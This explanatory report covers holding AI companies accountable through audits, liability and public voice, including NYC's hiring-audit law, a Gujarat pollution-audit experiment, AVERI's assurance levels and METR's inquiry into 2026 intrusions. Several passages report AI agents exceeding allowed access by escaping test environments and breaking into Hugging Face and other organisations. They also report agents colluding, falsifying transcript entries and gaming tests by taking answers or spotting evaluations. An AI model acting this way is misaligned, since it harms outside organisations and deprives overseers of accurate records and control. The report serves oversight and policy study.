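# Independent audits, legal liability and public voice as ways to hold AI companies accountable

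## What is being proposed, and the terms used

Three recommendations recur in debates about how to hold AI companies accountable. Independent bodies should audit the companies and their models. Companies should pay for the harm their systems cause once in use. Workers and citizens affected by AI should have a say in how employers and governments use it.

Audits are proposed because outsiders rarely have the records they would need to check a company's claim that it has tested a new model and found the risks acceptable. Liability rules determine who bears the loss when an AI system causes harm. Without them, a person harmed by a chatbot's dangerous advice or wrongly refused a loan by a program bears the loss, even if the company could have prevented it cheaply. Demands for a public voice come from people who had no part in the decision to use a system, such as job applicants whom software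 screens out or clerks whose work it takes over.

State legislators in the United States introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) in *Mapping AI Policy*. They advise identifying the harm precisely and then finding the actor best placed to prevent it. The second step is often hard because several companies may stand between a model and the person it affects.

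### From developer to user

Suppose a bank wants a chatbot on its website. Training a large language model, the software behind such chatbots, costs far more than most banks would spend, so the bank pays for access to another company's model. The company that trained the model is the developer. The bank is the deployer, which puts the system to use with customers, workers or the public. It writes the chatbot's instructions, connects it to price lists and perhaps to customers' accounts, and decides what the chatbot may do without a human checking. The customer who types in a question is the user. One company can be both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's own models.

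Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she can still cancel a transfer, and she loses the money because she relied on the answer. The developer may have trained a model that states guesses as facts. The bank may have loaded last year's terms or skipped the testing. Neither company has all the facts, since the developer may not know what the bank connected the model to, and the bank cannot inspect how the developer trained it.

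Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, says a cloud provider might also share the blame, and that open models, which anyone can download and adapt, make blame even harder to divide. The victim may not be a user. Axios describes an Australian who wanted a place in a fully booked gym class and left the task to an AI agent (a system that takes actions such as making bookings). The agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed another customer to make room for him. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with hosts and deployers sharing it if their own choices contributed to the harm.

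Many of the proposals apply only to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Several US laws and bills set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations used to train a model. Such a rule would apply to the bank's supplier but not to the bank.

### Evaluations, audits and investigations

Testing, auditing and investigating can reveal different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) groups a range of outside checks under the heading of third-party assessment.

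In an evaluation, testers give a model tasks, such as breaking into a mock computer network, and score the results. An audit is an outside examination of a company or system against a stated standard, and it ends in a reported conclusion. The company under examination is the auditee. An auditor might run evaluations, but could also read internal records, interview staff and check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Confidence in the result should depend on how much the auditor can examine, and the research institute AVERI has proposed a four-step scale for this, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Independent verification organisations (IVOs) are private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess developers or systems.

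An official investigation is a government inquiry into a suspected breach of the law or a particular event. Officials can usually compel a company to hand over evidence, and the inquiry can lead to a lawsuit or a penalty. In June 2026, for instance, 42 state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection, as Stan reported in *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (2026). OpenAI did not choose these investigators and cannot end their inquiry.

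Evaluations alone are a weak basis for trust, whoever runs them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed. The Center for Democracy and Technology adds that testers still struggle to build evaluations that measure what they are supposed to measure. Both problems remain if an auditor only repeats a company's tests.

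### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. The bank's customer would have to show that the bank or the developer was less careful than a careful company would have been. Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays, however careful they were. Courts have long applied it to blasting with explosives and to keeping wild animals. Product liability holds the makers and sellers of a defective product responsible for the harm it causes, so the dispute is largely about whether the product was defective. It mostly covers injury and damage to property, so it fits poorly when a customer has lost only money. It suits claims of physical harm better, and OpenAI faces about a dozen lawsuits, by Axios' count, with allegations that include wrongful death and mental distress.

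Much of the American debate is over whether AI companies should be strictly liable or liable only for negligence. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged Congress at a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 to adopt strict liability for AI developers (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). Ohm also thought that existing state law on civil wrongs could provide some of this accountability. He considered criminal law less promising because some hacking statutes require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote with human offenders in mind.

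Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence while the industry is still working out what reasonable care looks like. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. A claim can also succeed even if the AI model is opaque. Lior gives the example of a driverless car that runs a red light, where a court can infer fault from the event itself without examining the software.

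### Degrees of voice

A "say" over AI can mean very different amounts of power. The weakest form is a right to information. For example, a bank must tell its call-centre staff that it is bringing in a chatbot. Under a right to consultation, the bank must also ask for their views before it decides, but it can still go ahead if they object. If the staff have a veto, the bank cannot go ahead until they agree.

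In some countries employees exercise these rights through a works council, a body they elect that has legal rights to information, consultation or consent on workplace decisions. Co-determination is the strong form, in which workers' representatives can approve or block certain decisions by the employer. Workers without such rights can still bargain or strike, as Hollywood writers did partly over AI's threat to their livelihoods. The best-known way to involve the wider public is the citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot to hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations.

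The public still needs a voice after auditors have checked a system, as software for hiring and credit shows. Curl and Rozenshtein note that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them mutually exclusive. A hiring program cannot satisfy them all, so somebody has to choose, and technical skill gives an auditor no special right to choose on the applicants' behalf.

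### Voluntary frameworks and invited testers

Most of what AI companies do about risk is still voluntary. Some publish a frontier safety framework, a document in which a developer describes how it plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A few jurisdictions have begun to make parts of this practice law. Elsewhere, the company writes the framework, judges whether it has followed it and decides what to publish.

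Companies also bring in outside reviewers but set the terms, so a reviewer can be independent in its judgement and still depend on the company to decide what it examines. After one of the July 2026 intrusions, OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, for an analysis limited to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The groups published 91 pages, more than twice the length of OpenAI's own report.

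The federal government has so far left this arrangement in place. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump met AI executives at the White House, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point commitment to internal controls and independent audits. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

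### The intrusions of 2026

In the summer before the pledge, two of the signatories admitted to break-ins by their own models. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing for hacking ability had escaped a closed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The models took the test's answers from Hugging Face's database. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and announced it the week before. According to the Axios report *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face knew that an AI agent was responsible but not whose model powered it.

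OpenAI's news led Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, in incidents going back to April. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside firm that helped run the tests, had left the test machines connected to the internet. Anthropic considers the episode closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' values. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third.

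Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows of these failures only because the companies chose to report them. That seems right for Anthropic's three cases but only partly right for OpenAI's, because Hugging Face had already gone public without knowing who was responsible. Such gaps in knowledge are a problem for liability as well as oversight, because victims cannot sue if they have not noticed the damage or do not know who caused it. An audit might not have prevented the break-ins, but Anthropic concedes that closer review of its logs would have exposed the fault sooner, and an auditor can check whether a company reviews its logs.

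Political pressure grew quickly after the disclosures. By 24 July other AI executives were pressing OpenAI for more detail (Forlini, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). In early August 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve all its records of the breach (Stan, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026), and 51 House Democrats signed letters to OpenAI and Anthropic and called for hearings (Stanciuc, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Members of Congress also proposed bills on independent audits, powers to halt a model and liability for hacking by AI agents. The intrusions did much less to strengthen the case for a public voice, which supporters base mainly on examples from workplaces and public services.

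### Who wants what

Each recommendation can be adopted without the others. A legislature can require audits without changing liability law. Courts can award damages in a country with no AI auditors, and a works council with a veto can reject monitoring software that has passed every test. Lawmakers can also link the measures, most directly through a safe harbour, which legally protects a party that meets a stated condition, such as passing an audit. Freedman and Hadfield hope for a looser link, in which insurers use verifiers' findings to price the risk of catastrophe.

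People who worry most about catastrophic accidents, including many AI safety researchers, tend to prioritize outside checks. At the September hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, founder of the testing group Apollo Research, asked for mandatory evaluations during development and internal use, well before release. Hobbhahn also wanted companies to preserve the written reasoning AI agents produce as they work, so that others can trace what happened.

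Consumer and labour groups focus on people who are harmed or lose work. The consumer group Public Citizen asked Congress on 31 July to investigate the Hugging Face case and consider independent oversight, in its open letter *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). In its Tech Policy Press article, *The OpenAI Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, the group also asks what happened between when Hugging Face repelled the intrusion and when OpenAI noticed it. Lawyers for injured consumers are less inclined to wait for Congress. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several suits against AI companies, told Axios that existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can provide much of the accountability needed.

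AI companies accept outside checks in principle but argue over the terms. OpenAI told Roll Call that it supports federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". But parts of the industry objected to the auditing and data-sharing duties in a draft federal bill that proposed audits by licensed verifiers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

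Critics of regulation fear that rules will come too early or cost the United States its lead in AI. Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst both stressed competition with China at the hearing. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Don’t fear agentic AI. Fear Congress doing nothing about it*, urged Congress to avoid "premature rules" by first studying how businesses use agents. It also listed conflicting state laws as an obstacle to innovation. Many critics want to resolve such conflicts through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. These positions don't always follow party lines, though. Josh Hawley, the senator who called the hearing and wants AI companies to answer for reckless design, is also a Republican.

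## Two audit regimes that have been tested: hiring software in New York and factories in Gujarat

Most of the audit rules now under debate for AI companies are too new to have a track record, but two older schemes have one. New York City has required yearly bias audits of hiring software since July 2023, and several outsiders have checked how well this works. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential have had to hire environmental auditors since 1996, and four economists ran an experiment there on how to choose and pay them. The experiment dealt with a conflict of interest that also arises in AI audits, where auditors usually depend on the companies they audit for their income.

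### How New York's bias audit works

New York's Local Law 144 of 2021 applies to software that makes or heavily influences hiring or promotion decisions. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's official guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), says employers may not use such a tool in the city without a bias audit and notices to candidates. According to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), employers must engage an independent auditor each year and post a summary of the results on their websites. They must also tell candidates that software will assess them, which characteristics it looks at, and that they can ask for another selection process. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

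The central calculation is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software sends 50 of the men and 30 of the women on to the next round. The selection rate is 0.5 for men and 0.3 for women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.3 divided by 0.5, or 0.6. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

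A ratio of 0.6 would normally cause concern. US federal agencies use a rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence that a hiring method disadvantages a group. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues point out in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), so an employer can post a ratio of 0.6 and go on using the tool. Employers do post ratios below 0.8. Of the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues analysed, 53% contained at least one, always in a comparison by race or by race and sex together.

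### What the ratio leaves out

An impact ratio compares only outcomes, so it cannot show whether the software picked the better applicants or whether its scores relate to the job. The law requires figures only for sex, race and ethnicity, so an auditor can ignore age, disability and pregnancy. An auditor may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which has often removed Native American and Pacific Islander applicants from the results.

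For tools that give scores, the median is an odd threshold because employers set their own cut-offs. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives women a perfect ratio of 1. If the employer then interviews only the top 20 applicants, 16 men and 4 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.25.

Auditors also leave out applicants whose race or sex they do not know. Gerchick and colleagues estimated how much this could matter by considering the most extreme cases. In the example with a ratio of 0.6, suppose another 50 people of unknown sex had applied. If all 50 were women and the software rejected them, it would have selected 30 women out of 150, and the ratio would fall to 0.4. If it selected all 50, the ratio would rise to about 1.07. Some race or sex data was missing in 83% of the real audits, and by this method 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The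 researchers acknowledge that these extremes are unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others, the share of ratios below 0.8 was 28%.

The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found many identical results in audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted for tools from the vendor HireVue. If there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data. In at least one audit, the scores came from a random-number generator, so the result could not be used to learn how the tool treats real people.

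Some auditors share these concerns. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe building software to automate the audits at their firm, Eticas.ai. They say that the data requirements, the coverage of demographic groups and the impact ratio itself, among other things, need attention before other cities copy the law.

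### Few posted audits and weak enforcement

Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found 18 posted audits and 13 notices to candidates. Gerchick and colleagues, who counted 13 distinct audit reports in that study, searched for longer and had found 44 reports from 31 organisations by November 2024. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. The team could find no public register kept by the city, so they spent hundreds of hours searching careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Some employers had posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. The law requires an audit every year, but the team could find no 2024 successor for 12 of the 25 reports from 2023.

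A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool meets this definition, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains. For example, a retailer whose recruiter reads a software ranking alongside each applicant's CV can decide that the ranking counts for no more than the CV, and then it needs no audit. An outsider who finds no audit on the retailer's website cannot tell whether the retailer uses no software, uses software outside the definition or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". This discretion also gives an employer that expects an embarrassing ratio a reason to read the definition narrowly.

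The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, can demand records that outsiders never see. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in December 2025. The department waited for complaints, but many never reached it. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's hotline, and 75% of them were misrouted.

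The department had also reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They criticized the department for not using its own enforcement workbook and not consulting the city's technology office. Both reviews dealt with what the companies had published, so neither shows whether the numbers in the audits were right.

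The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and ask for demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by DCI Consulting, a firm that sells these audits, advised employers to prepare for stronger enforcement.

Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has since become commissioner, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has expanded the department's budget and staff. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. Levine's AI strategy relies heavily on enforcing existing laws, according to *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation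 and protections*, the labour newspaper The Chief's account of an October 2026 council hearing. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published in 2025, so a public penalty would be the clearest sign of change. But extra staff can do little about employers that have correctly concluded that the law's definition doesn't cover them.

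### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Even with better enforcement, employers and software vendors in New York would still hire their own auditors. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client, while one known for leniency may attract others. The published bias audits don't show how often this distorts the results, because they include no second measurement to compare against. The Gujarat experiment did include a second measurement, of pollution.

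For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator. Under the existing scheme, each factory hired and paid its own audit firm. The firm was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in the factory's waste water and smoke, and report to the factory and the regulator. The regulator could strike off auditors for false reports, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a factory that filed no audit risked closure. But factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At such prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

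The sample was 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them in textiles. A lottery placed 233 under a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one. In the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and a central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and at the same point in the factory. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely auditors' readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

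Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. For particulates in boiler smoke, the auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, including 73% in a narrow band just below it. The repeat measurements showed that 59% were over it. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The new system cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at the factories in the new system, so it is unlikely that the improvement came only from better auditors joining.

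About six months after the last audit visits, factories in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread). Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be due to chance.

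The improvement came from the dirtiest factories. The regulator seldom cut off a factory's power or threatened to close it for slightly exceeding a limit, but it did so in more than 70% of cases with readings over ten times the limit. The worst polluters therefore had the most to lose from an honest report. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system enlarge the estimated effect. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They prefer the uncapped estimate because those factories had long records of violations, which suggests that the readings were genuine. They tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits.

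### Which part of the treatment worked

The experiment tested the new system as a package of random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and accuracy bonuses. The combination worked, but the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed, because 473 factories were too few to test the parts separately.

The bonuses, which began only in the second year, probably made auditors more honest. Reported pollution at factories in the new system fell through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonuses started, though something else could have changed at the same time. The evidence on repeat measurements is weaker. Audit firms that had recently had a reading checked became more accurate at factories under the old system, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there too.

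Duflo and colleagues rely mainly on economic reasoning to support random assignment and central payment. Auditors could pocket higher pay if nobody checked their work. Repeat measurements would do less good if factories could still choose a lenient auditor the following year. And random assignment at the old price would leave auditors without enough money to do the measurements. This is a good argument for keeping the reforms together. Legislatures writing payment rules into newer AI audit laws and bills therefore cannot cite Gujarat as proof that changing only who pays will work.

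### How far the lesson carries to AI

Duflo and colleagues believe that all markets for outside audits suffer from this conflict of interest. In every such market they knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly. New York's hiring audits follow the same pattern. One auditor there declares whether a tool has "passed" its standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. That could be because the auditor is lenient or because employers quietly dropped tools that did badly.

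The remedy is harder to copy for hiring audits because they are less consistent than pollution readings. A pollution reading has a unit, a legal limit and a standard procedure, so an engineer who returns ten days later can check it. For hiring audits, the law requires auditors to calculate impact ratios by dividing each group's rate by the rate of the most selected group, so no ratio should be above 1. In 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, at least one ratio was. Auditors had disagreed about which groups to include in the comparison.

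Frontier models are harder to audit this way because there is no agreed unit for how dangerous a model is. A second auditor could rerun a company's tests on a saved copy of the model, which in some ways is easier than returning to a factory whose output changes from day to day. But matching scores would show only that the company or its first auditor reported the tests honestly, not that the tests were good. Gujarat's methods are therefore better suited to narrower questions, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised.

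The supply of auditors also differs. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked at the factories in the sample, and the new system attracted more interest in taking part than it could use. Gerchick and colleagues identified only 11 auditors of hiring software in New York, three of which produced more than half of the reports. Auditors for frontier models are likely to be scarce too, because they must understand the most advanced systems without working for the companies that build them. If there are few auditors and few developers, a lottery will repeatedly pair the same organisations, and an auditor may want to stay on good terms with a company it expects to audit again.

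Yearly rotation would also waste the time an auditor spends learning how a developer works. For complex businesses, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year. They add that auditors in a market with few firms may have more reason to protect their reputations, but they believe, based on recent American experience, that reputation is not enough without a regulator.

Auditors also need access. A pollution auditor can take a sample where the waste water leaves the factory, but an AI auditor may see only what the company agrees to show. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that Local Law 144 does not specify how auditors should get access to an algorithm, what evidence they should collect or how to interpret it. Paying auditors from a central pool would not settle those questions.

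The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that used its powers. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off utilities at least once to about 10% of the factories that later submitted audits. More honest auditors would give New York's job applicants better information, but Local Law 144 sets no penalty for a bad impact ratio. An employer could accurately publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the software.

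## The AVERI proposal for auditing AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should examine the whole company that develops an AI model, whereas a bias audit in New York covers one hiring tool and a pollution audit in Gujarat covers one factory. Miles Brundage, the lead author, works at AVERI. The more than 40 co-authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, testing groups that could gain work from such audits.

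Under the proposal, outside experts would use confidential information to check whether a developer's statements about safety and security are true. They would also check whether its practices meet the law, industry standards and its own policies. Private auditors would do the work, because governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists. Public authorities would set minimum rules and punish negligent auditors. The proposal covers developers whose models perform within a year of the best available, however much computing power went into training them. It excludes companies that only deploy other developers' models and mostly sets aside models that anyone can download.

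### Why audit the whole company

An audit can be right about the model it examined and still give a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. A developer runs many models, including research models that it never releases and versions with fewer safeguards for particular customers. An auditor could find the public chatbot well controlled and never see a riskier model in the research department. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was a research model that the company used only internally, so an audit of its public products would have missed it.

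A result can also mislead because the system around a model changes. If the developer gives the model a new tool or loosens a filter, earlier tests no longer describe what customers are using. Combining safe components can also create risks. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it when other software splits the job into many harmless-looking steps. And a company may protect its public service well but poorly guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A thief could then run the model without the company's filters.

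Under the AVERI proposal, auditors would examine a company's models, computing hardware and governance. Training a large model takes a lot of computing power, so a gap in the hardware records may be a sign of a model that the auditors haven't been told about. Governance includes who can stop a release, what the company does after an incident and whether its staff cut corners.

### Four kinds of risk, and the evidence an auditor needs

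The audits would cover four categories of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as fraud, cyberattacks or help with making weapons
- unintended behaviour, such as an AI agent permanently deleting critical files
- failures of information security, such as the theft of a model or of users' data
- what Brundage and colleagues call emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or its encouragement of self-harm

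They compared these categories with the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm from AI. The categories covered every case except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as driverless car accidents, and those that did no very significant harm. This is a useful check on known problems, but it cannot show whether the list covers harms that have yet to happen. The list deliberately omits slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

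How much an auditor can learn about a model depends on the type of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send the model questions and read its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, and white-box access gives a full view, including the weights and training data. Auditors may also need a version of the model without safeguards, since they learn little from refusals about what the model could do if the safeguards failed.

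Much of the other evidence an auditor might read is ordinary company paperwork, such as board minutes, incident reports, records of computing use, user complaints and the emails in which managers approved a release. Interviews would show whether staff follow the written procedures. To protect trade secrets, auditors could work at the company's offices on monitored computers, or each could see only part of the material. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do.

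### The four AI Assurance Levels

A high AI Assurance Level (AAL) means that an audit's findings are reliable, not that they are favourable. An auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor. Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost figures are very uncertain. Their dates for the two upper levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
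|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditor examines one system, with black-box access to several versions. The auditor can read the model's written reasoning and switch off some filters. It also sees a few internal documents about the system and largely trusts what the company says. It might conclude that it found no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. It would probably miss abilities that only skilled prompting brings out, and it could not detect deliberate concealment. The paper counts METR's earlier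 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first audits at this level.

An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It gets grey-box access to the most important systems, samples of training logs, records of release decisions and interviews with staff in several departments. It repeats some of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. It could report that the company's results are reliable and that managers followed their own rules before a particular release. The audit should reveal careless work and cherry-picked results. But the auditor assumes that its samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it, so it could miss a secret training run.

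At AAL-3, auditors can examine anything in the company. They have white-box access to every model, see internal messages about safety and follow large training runs as they happen. They could state that the company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. They assume that their monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Someone other than the company must pay them.

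AAL-4 is for situations in which a well-funded company might cheat at every opportunity. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They would trust very little beyond well-studied methods of encryption. Their conclusions could be reliable enough to verify compliance with an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

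Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They suggest, for example, counting a company as leading if in the past year it produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time.

They do not think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are feasible yet, mainly because an auditor would have to be sure it had seen everything. An employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, or disable a safety feature in moments. Researchers are working on ways to prove what a company's chips have been doing. They are also working on cryptographic proofs that would confirm a fact about a model without exposing the model, but these still take too much computing power to use at scale. A method for confidential testing has worked in trials with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small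 systems not in commercial use.

### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

The inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI requested, shows what outsiders can learn when a company gives them access on its own terms. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July. This period began 11 days earlier than Fortune reported, but nearly all the records came from 7 July or later.

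The inquiry covered seven questions, including which models took part, whether they worked together and whether they hid what they did. It did not cover how training produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. Yet METR had itself called for independent inquiries into root causes, according to the headline of The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

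METR took no fee, but it accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. It needed the credits to run AI agents, which did most of the reading because the records were far too long for three people to read. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, points out that these agents ran on a model from the same family as those under investigation. According to METR, that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had itself taken part in the attack.

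The researchers had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not search its systems themselves. They first received about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they objected that this selection was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a much broader search, including some they already had. They also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it.

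With this material, METR established that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR also concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the test would score them, whereas The Decoder had reported earlier that their goal was to steal the test's answers.

METR believes it had slightly more than 90% of the relevant activity on the agents' main message board. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones. The AI agents doing the analysis made mistakes that took the researchers some time to notice, and METR could not rule out that these agents had lied. METR also did not check OpenAI's own report on the incident, which it saw only after publication.

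OpenAI could also remove any confidential information from the text, except a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report to the company had more than 100. METR says that OpenAI cut nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the text notes it. METR stands by its findings, but admits that its decisions about wording and redactions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* also appeared, blamed OpenAI for the restrictions. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes.

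METR's inquiry seems closest to AAL-1, though this is an interpretation and not a rating by METR or AVERI. METR saw original transcripts and talked with staff, which is more than AAL-1 requires. But an AAL-2 audit would take months, and the auditors would study how the company makes decisions and repeat some of its tests. METR had six days to examine a single incident and depended on OpenAI to collect the evidence. The inquiry was not strictly an audit, because METR was not measuring OpenAI against a standard. Still, the credits alone were worth as much as a typical AAL-1 audit is supposed to cost in total, so AVERI's estimates may be too low for cases with this much data.

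### Weak tests, expiring results and secrecy

Better access does not help much if the tests are poor. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title. It was published after major AI companies had promised to let outside evaluators examine their operations. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are no generally accepted, detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. Test questions leak into training data, and the results of attempts to break a model's safeguards depend on the tester's skill.

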